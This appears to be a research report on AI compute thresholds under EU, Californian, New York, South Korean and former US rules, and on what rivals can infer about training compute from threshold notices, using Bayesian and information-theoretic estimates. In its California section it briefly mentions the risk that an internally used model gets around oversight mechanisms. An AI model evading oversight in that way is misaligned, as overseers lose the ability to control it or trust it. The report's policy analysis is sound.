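# What rivals can infer when an AI developer is known to have crossed a compute or capability threshold

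## What is a threshold notice, and which notices can a rival see?

Laws and company policies use compute thresholds and capability thresholds to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) models need extra oversight. A developer whose model crosses one may have to assess whether the model could cause large-scale harm, protect it against theft, report accidents, or tell a public authority that the model exists. The European Union, California and South Korea have compute thresholds in force as of December 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

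The thresholds are public, so competitors who learn that a company has crossed one also learn something about its progress. The rules differ a good deal on whether competitors can find out. The EU requires a confidential filing, often before training starts. California doesn't require companies to announce the crossing, but those past the threshold must publish documents from which an attentive rival can infer it.

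### Compute, capability and crossings

A developer trains a model by running a large body of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, a little at each step. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic calculation, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, counted as the relevant rule prescribes. For language models, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training data). By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and about 17 trillion training tokens takes roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, which is the EU's threshold. The threshold in California, New York and South Korea is 10^26, ten times higher.

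Regulators like this number because a developer can work it out in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure, which companies can estimate fairly easily, but call it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A capability threshold instead describes an ability, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, and extra safeguards become due when tests or other evidence show that a model has it. Most capability thresholds are in companies' own safety policies, although the EU's law also contains one.

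*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that every existing compute regime applies to training and that none attaches a duty to inference, the computing a finished model does to answer a question. A developer that gets better answers by letting an old model compute for longer therefore triggers no new notice under these regimes.

A crossing here means a model or developer passing a threshold, whether or not anyone hears of it. A threshold notice states that a crossing has happened or will happen, but doesn't give the margin. The notice is confidential if only a regulator sees it and public if rivals can see it.

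Four events are easy to confuse: the developer plans the training run and sets aside the chips, the training compute passes the threshold, the developer tells a regulator, and rivals find out. They may happen in a different order, and some may never happen.

Suppose a training run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days. It passes the EU's threshold on day 5 and California's on day 50. If the developer settles on the plan 60 days before the start and intends to sell the model in Europe, its EU filing is due within two weeks of that decision, about a month and a half before training begins. California requires no filing on day 50 itself. If the model goes on sale four months after training ends, customers and competitors first see it on about day 220, along with the report that Californian law requires at release. A rival who somehow learned of the EU filing on its due date would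 know almost nine months earlier than one who waited for the launch, so it matters a great deal whether the filing stays confidential.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

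The Act sorts general-purpose models into an ordinary tier and a tier with "systemic risk". The European Commission's rough test for the ordinary tier is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission writes that this capability threshold is not a fixed level of ability and that it expects the threshold to rise as models improve.

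A standard like this is hard for a developer to apply to a model that does not exist yet. The Act therefore presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (the systemic-risk presumption). The Commission may add benchmarks or change the threshold through secondary legislation. Unless it does, compute triggers the duty to notify, either directly or through a rule about modified models described below.

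#### When the notification falls due

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, the company behind the model (the "provider" in the Act) must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks can start when the model crosses the threshold or when "it becomes known" that it will. For a large run, that knowledge nearly always comes before the crossing.

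The guidelines explain that training on this scale takes months of planning and that the company has to allocate its chips before it begins. The European Commission therefore wants providers to estimate their total training compute before they start the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general abilities from a mass of data. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it falls short, the provider must track its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission when it becomes clear that the total will exceed the threshold. The Commission says more simply in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

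An EU notification thus usually describes a plan. A developer may shrink or abandon a run after filing and never cross the threshold. Developers also sometimes cross it before telling anyone, because they underestimated a run or extended it.

#### What the filing contains

Besides confirming that the threshold is crossed, the filing should give the provider's estimate of the compute in FLOP to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25) and describe how the provider arrived at it. That is precise enough to distinguish 2.3 × 10^25 from 2.4 × 10^25, a difference of about four per cent, although the estimate itself may well be rougher. The regulator therefore knows how far past the threshold the company expects to go. An outsider who learns only that a filing exists has a threshold notice in the strict sense, which is confirmation of the crossing without the compute estimate.

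A provider can also argue in the same filing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It should support this with actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding the model's architecture, parameter count, number of training examples and training techniques. A filing with all of these details would contain most of what a competitor might want to know.

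All of this relies on the developer's own account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime can independently check by technical means whether a reported compute figure is accurate, or whether a company has disclosed every run it should have.

Compute alone does not determine whether a model is in the systemic-risk tier. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 can argue for an exception. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, but the model leaves the tier if the Commission accepts it. The Commission can also designate a model, even one below the line, as posing systemic risk because its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reassess that designation.

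#### When a changed model counts as new

Companies usually keep modifying a model after its main training run. They fine-tune it, compress it, train it further for particular skills and sell the results under new names. The Act's duties apply to models, so someone has to decide which of these versions count as new models.

The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, and it counts anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, as part of the same model. A company can therefore release several named versions under one notification, but a new large pre-training run starts a new model, which needs its own notification if it is big enough. This matters to anyone trying to count a developer's runs from its notices. Compute also adds up over the model's life. If a company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, the model is below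 the threshold, but another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of further training would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and take the model over it, possibly long after it went on sale.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Often the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it. In that case, if the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A systemic-risk model modified beyond the threshold is still presumed to be a systemic-risk model, and the modifier has to notify the Commission.

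A company can therefore owe a notification without having done a training run close to 10^25 FLOP itself. Suppose it takes a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and modifies it using another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The modification uses more than a third of the original compute, so the company must file. A rival who inferred from the filing that the company had done a run of at least 10^25 FLOP would overstate the compute it used by a factor of at least 2.5. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications were likely to meet the one-third test yet, so most filings probably reflect a large run by the filing company.

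#### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. These limits are easy to reconcile with early notification when a developer plans to sell its next model in Europe, but harder when a developer trains a very large model and uses it only internally.

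The guidelines partly address this by counting a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the point. A model that writes code for a company's commercial products might therefore qualify, while one that only helps with research on the next model might not. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds several ways the Act could cover internal use, including a definition that covers supplying an AI system "for own use", but adds that key boundaries remain untested. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a chapter on this problem, calls the question open. *Beyond Training*, by contrast, credits the researcher Pistillo with establishing that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow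 exceptions. No court has ruled on this, so the more cautious view, that the question is still open, seems better.

When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos, competitors worldwide learned of it, but outsiders could not tell whether the Commission had received a formal notice. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, under a security programme called Project Glasswing. The law firm CMS wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. CMS also cited POLITICO reporting that left unclear whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had been able to use Mythos. The Decoder reported in *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* that the AI Office was in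 regular dialogue with Anthropic, but The Decoder could not establish that they had discussed Mythos.

#### What outsiders can see

Providers send their notifications through EU SEND, which ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of what they share, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also use it to send incident reports and the safety documents that go with the EU's voluntary code of practice. Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, expressly applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to the information the Commission obtains about risk assessment and security, including trade secrets.

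The Commission has said little about individual models. It has confirmed that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025, but has not named models or dates. At a press briefing on 11 September 2026, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, discussed restricting or recalling models and said that the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. But *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reported that the Commission would not comment on which model versions are available in the EU. If officials won't discuss even that, a rival should not expect them to confirm a notification about a model still in training.

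The Act has one mechanism that would turn these private filings into a public signal. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list. It also does not require compute figures, so a list of names would be enough. Such a list would be a public threshold notice almost exactly as defined above.

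What rivals could learn from such a list would depend on when the Commission added models to it. If it added each model on receiving the notification, rivals could learn of training runs that had not begun. If it waited until release, they would learn little new. The trade-secret clause allows the Commission to wait. Because the list records the Commission's classification, it would omit a model that was granted an exception and could include a designated model with compute below 10^25.

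No published list of systemic-risk models is known as of December 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the duties of providers, the Commission's new tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, and a first list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but it mentions no list of systemic-risk models. This does not rule out a list, since the Commission could have put one on a little-read page or published one in the autumn, after the announcement. Still, an announcement of this kind would probably have pointed to a list if one had been available.

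For now, outsiders in Europe must rely on less direct evidence, such as which companies have signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, so signing it suggests that a company has such a model or expects to have one. The signature does not identify a particular model or show when any model crossed the threshold.

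The other trace is the summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. Since this duty begins in the ordinary tier, at around 10^23 FLOP, a summary does not show that a model has come anywhere near 10^25. Many summaries are also missing or hard to find. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found 39 and judged that another 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It came across the dedicated pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident, and OpenAI kept its summary on a general help page about the AI Act. Google had published one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral issued separate summaries for models within a family, some with different market release dates. OpenAI had a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and AIAL could not tell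 whether this meant that the two shared a base model. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which it found a summary. AIAL used Luna and Sol's size and technical standing to decide whether they posed systemic risk. It cited no official list of such models, which is consistent with there being none.

### California

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It does not require developers to tell a regulator or the public that they have crossed its threshold, but its publication duties apply only to developers that have crossed it or are on their way to doing so. A reader can therefore infer the crossing from the publication.

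Under the Act, a frontier model is a broadly capable model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a model can cross the threshold in stages here too. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's rule therefore applies to the company for some purposes and to the model for others, whereas the EU's applies to each model separately.

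Every large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, which standards it follows and how it secures its models. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The framework need not mention any particular model's compute, but rivals can still learn from its existence, because only large frontier developers have to publish one. A company that publishes a document as its SB 53 framework reveals that it has used more than 10^26 operations on a single model, or has begun a run that will. For a household-name technology company, whose revenue was never in doubt, only the compute is new information. Because the definition includes companies that have merely started training, the framework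 can in principle appear before the company crosses the compute threshold.

A published framework is strong evidence that a company is covered by the Act only if the company itself ties the framework to its status under the Act. Leading developers published similar safety policies for years before the Act existed, and a company close to the threshold may publish early to reassure customers or as a precaution. The absence of a framework is harder to interpret, because the company may be below the compute threshold, be a start-up with little revenue, or be breaking the law. The signal also comes only once, since a company that is already covered can start more training runs without having to change its framework.

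Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report includes details such as the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The report doesn't have to give a compute figure, but publishing one under this requirement shows that the model itself is above 10^26 operations, which the framework cannot show. Under the Act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so a company can let outside testers use a model without publishing a report.

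By the time the report appears, rivals can usually try the model themselves. The report confirms which side of the threshold the model falls on but adds little warning.

A rival would most like to see the stage between training and release, but that stage stays confidential. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. The company must review its assessments before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. An official who reads these summaries may learn of a powerful unreleased model well before the market does, though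 probably later than an official in Brussels, since there has to be something to assess. The public sees only the company's general method, with no information about the particular model. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, provided they explain what kind of information they removed.

### New York, South Korea and the US federal government

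New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it produces no notices. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds the two states' provisions on internal use nearly identical, including the public framework and the confidential quarterly summaries. A developer that already complies in California will mostly publish the same documents again, so rivals will learn little from the New York versions.

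New York differs in having a dedicated supervisor, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If that office publishes the names of the developers it supervises, rivals will no longer need to infer from a framework that a company is covered. Such a register would list companies, so it would show that a developer had become covered but would not change with its later training runs.

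South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its safety duties cover AI systems that reach 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, a threshold the government set by decree, and that meet further conditions on how advanced and risky they are. The company must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a system for handling incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The submission reports on safety work, so officials learn of any crossing indirectly.

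The United States had a federal notice for a while, closer in design to the EU's than to California's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. It covered both planned and ongoing training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order also required reporting on large computing clusters, with thresholds of 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on training runs above the threshold that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The department would have kept these reports confidential. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025,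 and the proposal never became a final rule.

If it had gone ahead, quarterly reporting would have given the federal government a running record of large training plans, which competitors could have seen only through a leak. Several bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in late 2026, but none has become law, so none requires a notice.

### The rules side by side

The table separates filings that only officials see from documents that rivals can also read. Only the EU has a rule in force under which crossing a threshold, or planning to cross it, starts a deadline. Every document a rival can read today is required for some purpose other than reporting a crossing, and most are published when the model is released.

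| Rule and document | Trigger | Model or company | When due | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: notification | More than 10^25 FLOP, reached or foreseeable; also large modifications of systemic-risk models | Model | Within two weeks of the crossing or of knowing that it will come, often before training starts | The Commission only; includes a FLOP figure |
| EU AI Act: list under Article 52(6) | Classification as a systemic-risk model | Model | No date in the Act | Public by law; no list has come to light as of December 2026 |
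| EU AI Act: training-content summary | General-purpose model, roughly 10^23 FLOP and above | Model, though some providers cover a whole family | On placing the model on the market | Public; does not show a 10^25 crossing |
| California SB 53: framework | A model above 10^26 operations, finished or in training, and revenue above $500 million | Company | While the company is covered; yearly review | Public; marks the company as covered |
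| California SB 53: transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Model | At or before deployment | Public; no compute figure |
| California SB 53: internal-use summary | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, large developers only | Company, about its models | Normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services only |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Company and model | From 1 January 2027 | Framework public; internal-use summaries confidential |
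| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP and further conditions | AI system | After the company has carried out its safety duties | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) and the 2024 Commerce proposal (never final) | More than 10^26 operations, planned or under way; large clusters | Company, about its runs and clusters | Quarterly under the proposal, looking six months ahead | Federal government only |

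## How much does one notice tell a rival about training compute?

A threshold notice shows only whether a developer's training compute has passed the line. The answer to a yes-or-no question like this carries at most one bit of information on average, and far less when the rival was already fairly sure of it. In December 2026, Google would learn almost nothing about OpenAI's compute from a notice at 10^25 FLOP. The same notice about a company that Google had dismissed as too small could raise Google's estimate of that company's compute several-fold.

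### Updating on a notice

A rival's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different amounts of training compute before it sees the notice, and its posterior is the updated set afterwards. Training compute varies so widely that its base-10 logarithm is easiest to work with. On this scale, 10^26 FLOP becomes 26, and each increase of 1 means ten times as much compute.

As an illustration, suppose a rival's central guess for the training compute of a developer's largest run is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rival sees about a two-thirds chance that the truth lies between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. This corresponds to a normal prior on the base-10 logarithm of the compute, with a mean of 25.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The rival then learns that the developer has crossed 10^26 FLOP.

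Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of any amount of compute x:

P(x | notice) = P(notice | x) × P(x) / P(notice)

The rival multiplies its prior probability for each amount of compute by the chance of a notice if that amount were the true one, then divides by the overall chance of a notice so that the probabilities add up to one. If notices are perfectly reliable, the chance of a notice is 1 for every amount above the 10^26 threshold and 0 for every amount below it. The rival therefore rules out everything below the threshold and scales up the rest. The threshold is 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and 34.5 per cent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so each amount above the threshold becomes 2.9 times as likely as before.

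What remains is the right-hand part of a bell curve. Let μ and σ be the old mean and standard deviation, let a be the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations, and let λ be the height of the standard bell curve at a divided by the area to its right. Then:

new mean = μ + σλ

new standard deviation = σ × √(1 + aλ − λ²)

With a = 0.4, λ is 1.069, so the mean rises to 26.33 and the standard deviation falls to 0.27. In FLOP, the rival's central estimate goes from 6.3 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26, a bit more than triple.

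A rival learns much less from a notice at the EU's threshold of 10^25. That threshold is 1.6 standard deviations below the rival's mean estimate, so the rival already thought a crossing 94.5 per cent likely. The notice moves the mean only to 25.86 and the standard deviation to 0.45. This raises the central estimate of compute by about 15 per cent, which is small compared with the rival's remaining uncertainty.

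### Measuring the news in bits

Surprisal measures how unexpected an event is. An event of probability p has a surprisal of −log2 p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss has one bit, an event with a one-in-four chance has two, and a certain event has zero. In the illustration, the notice at 10^26 has a surprisal of 1.54 bits and the notice at 10^25 has 0.08.

The figure of 1.54 doesn't contradict the limit of one bit, because the limit applies to the average over both possible answers. A rival who sees no notice learns something too, and the less likely a notice was, the less its absence reveals. Weighting each answer's surprisal by its probability gives the entropy of the signal:

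H = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

Entropy peaks at one bit when p is one half, which happens when the threshold equals the rival's median estimate. The table gives the results for both thresholds, still assuming that every crossing produces a notice the rival can see.

| | Threshold 10^25 | Threshold 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior probability of a notice | 0.945 | 0.345 |
| Surprisal of a notice | 0.08 bits | 1.54 bits |
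| Surprisal of no notice | 4.19 bits | 0.61 bits |
| Entropy (average information) | 0.31 bits | 0.93 bits |
| Mean after a notice | 25.86 | 26.33 |
| Mean after no notice | 24.79 | 25.52 |

### When there is no notice

At 10^25, the absence of a notice is the most informative entry in the table. On these assumptions, a rival who was 94.5 per cent sure of a crossing and then sees no notice should cut its central estimate of training compute about tenfold. In practice, a sensible rival would first ask whether a notice was due and whether it could have seen one.

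Let r be the probability that a developer past the threshold produces a notice that the rival can see. This covers several things at once: whether the law applies to the developer, whether the developer complies, and whether the notice is public. If p is the prior probability of a crossing, the probability that the developer has crossed despite the silence is p(1 − r)/(1 − pr). For the threshold of 10^26, the illustration gives:

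| Chance that a crossing leads to a visible notice (r) | Probability of a crossing, given silence | Mean after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 25.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 25.56 |
| 0.66 | 0.15 | 25.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 25.69 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 25.80 |

The compliance rate in the middle row comes from a related duty. By AIAL's count, developers had published roughly two thirds of the training-content summaries that the EU requires. If developers failed to give threshold notices as often, there would still be a 15 per cent chance that a developer with no notice had crossed the threshold.

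For many developers r is close to zero, because EU notifications are confidential and California does not require a framework from start-ups with little revenue. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many models will pass the thresholds, adds that neither the EU nor the US would apply its rules to a model that a company trains and offers only in another jurisdiction, such as China. If such a company reports nothing, rivals have no reason to revise their prior.

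If only half of all crossings led to a notice, the surprisal of a notice would rise from 1.54 to 2.54 bits. The rival's posterior for compute would not change, because the extra bit is about the developer's willingness to file.

A rival may also infer a crossing that never happened. A company may publish a safety framework as a precaution, or notify the EU of a run that it later cancels. If one in ten developers below the threshold did something that a rival would mistake for a notice, then after an apparent notice the probability of a real crossing would be 84 per cent, and the mean would rise to 26.20 rather than 26.33. This matters most for California, where the rival has to infer the crossing from a document written for another purpose.

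All of this applies to silence at one moment. A long silence from a company that used to publish regularly is a different kind of evidence, and what rivals can infer from it depends on how often that company trains.

### What rivals already know

The illustration's prior was made up, but real rivals can base theirs on a lot of evidence. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and hardware, identified 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute as of mid-2025. It estimated that another 22 were below that threshold but couldn't rule out that they were above it. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had estimates above 10^26.

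The 33 models came from twelve developers, with 19 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI marked none of its estimates for those 19 as high-precision. For eight of them, all from OpenAI or Google, it gave no figure and argued only that such a good model from a company with so much hardware must have used more than 10^25 FLOP. The high-precision estimates were for models from companies such as Meta, Nvidia and ByteDance, whose models had known parameter counts and dataset sizes, and from xAI, which talked about its hardware and training times.

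According to its *Estimation* page, Epoch AI uses the developer's own figure for training compute where one is reported. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the model's size and training data, at six operations per parameter per token. If those details are secret, it multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice, typically 30 to 50 per cent for a large run. The page's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, which took 2,500 chip-days on hardware with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30 per cent utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

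When even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows and reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, it withheld the compute of known models and tried to estimate it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly puts the model above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which get some of their performance from extra computing when they answer. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method is of little use to rivals for the newest ones.

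Epoch AI's database grades its estimates of training compute by their 90 per cent intervals, which extend a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The illustration's standard deviation of 0.5 gives a 90 per cent interval of a factor of 6.6 either way, so the rival's estimate is less precise than a "Confident" one but more precise than a "Likely" one.

These error bands allow a rough estimate of how much a notice at 10^26 would have added to what a rival knew about particular models. The table treats each of Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates as the centre of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The mid-2025 list uses slightly different precision labels from the database, so the calculation assumes an error factor of 3 for high precision, 10 for low precision and 31 for speculative.

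| Model | Estimate (FLOP) and label | Probability above 10^26 | Surprisal of a notice at 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26, high precision | 0.99 | 0.02 bits |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | 0.58 | 0.79 bits |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, low precision | 0.37 | 1.42 bits |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25, high precision | 0.07 | 3.76 bits |

A notice about Grok-3 would have been redundant because xAI had already said so much. A notice about Llama 3.1-405B would have startled a rival, who would probably have concluded that the regulator counted something Epoch AI didn't. At the EU's threshold, none of the four notices would have given a rival more than 0.15 bits of information.

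Epoch AI's own figures for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 slightly below the $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 in a footnote, but uses $200 million for its pre-training in the main text. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a dollar bought OpenAI as much compute as it bought xAI, even $200 million would correspond to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is three times the figure in the list and above the threshold. The Grok 4 estimate is shaky, because it rests largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". A reliable notice at 10^26 FLOP would have settled whether GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold.

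Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from a model's main training compute, while California's law adds the two together. The difference hardly mattered when developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Since late 2024 they have scaled up the later stages very quickly, so a model could now cross the legal threshold while a public database still lists its training compute as below that threshold.

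### Chips are easier to count than training runs

Outsiders know more about the hardware a company has than about how the company uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had about 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory were in between. Even the widest interval, for Meta's laboratory, spans only a factor of 2.7, compared with a factor of 9 for a training-compute estimate that Epoch AI labels "Confident".

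An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second at the usual precision, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a tenth of OpenAI's chips could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about 17 days, and a tenth of SpaceXAI's could do it in about seven weeks. Any of the five companies could therefore have crossed the threshold without much strain, so a rival learns from a notice only that the company chose to cross it.

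The EU's threshold is lower still. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete that many runs each month. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could cross the EU's threshold more than once a day.

A rival that knows a company's total compute still doesn't know the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. If a rival knows the size of a company's fleet to within a factor of 1.5 but doesn't know whether the largest run used 2% or 20% of the year's compute, its estimate of that run is still uncertain by a factor of ten. A notice could narrow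 that range only if the threshold falls inside it.

### The forecasts, and what became of them

A notice at a fixed threshold becomes less informative as the whole industry moves past it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the rival in the illustration raised its estimate at that rate, the information it gained from a notice at 10^26 would fall from 1.54 bits to 0.25 after one year and to about 0.01 after two.

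Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimated how quickly the number of models above the thresholds would grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then used the historical pattern to estimate the sizes of other models relative to it. Kumar and Manning started from the total stock of AI compute, assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divided that share among models of different sizes. Both fitted their projections to Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

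| Forecast | Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, median (range of scenarios) | 10^26 | about 10 | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | 10^25 | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) |
| Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | 10^26 | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | 10^27 | 0 (0 to 0) | 2 (0 to 5) |

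Epoch AI's latest detailed tally seems to be from mid-2025, so these forecasts are hard to check against the real numbers for late 2026. The evidence since then is patchy. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass the EU's threshold, which fits the forecast of 32 more during the year. A summary of Epoch AI's findings that mentions data from summer 2026 still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. That entry may be out of date, since the largest data center in the summary is only half the size of the one in the November figures.

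Reportedly, no training run above 10^27 operations had become public more than a year after Grok 4, although fivefold annual growth would have taken the frontier to about 2.5 × 10^27 by then. Growth may have stalled, or developers may have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their runs. The second explanation is more likely because developers have expanded their chip fleets. Forecasters still treat the matter as open. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 operations before June 2027, and notes that the exact compute of most frontier models is often proprietary.

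Trends can also fail for a particular company. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, so a rival who trusted the pattern would have expected GPT-5 to use around 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found it could get more from extra training on a smaller model. If the rival's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, a notice that GPT-5 had crossed 10^26 FLOP would have given it almost no information. A reliable statement that GPT-5 had stayed below that threshold, which no current rule produces, would have carried nearly eight bits.

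### Where a notice is still news

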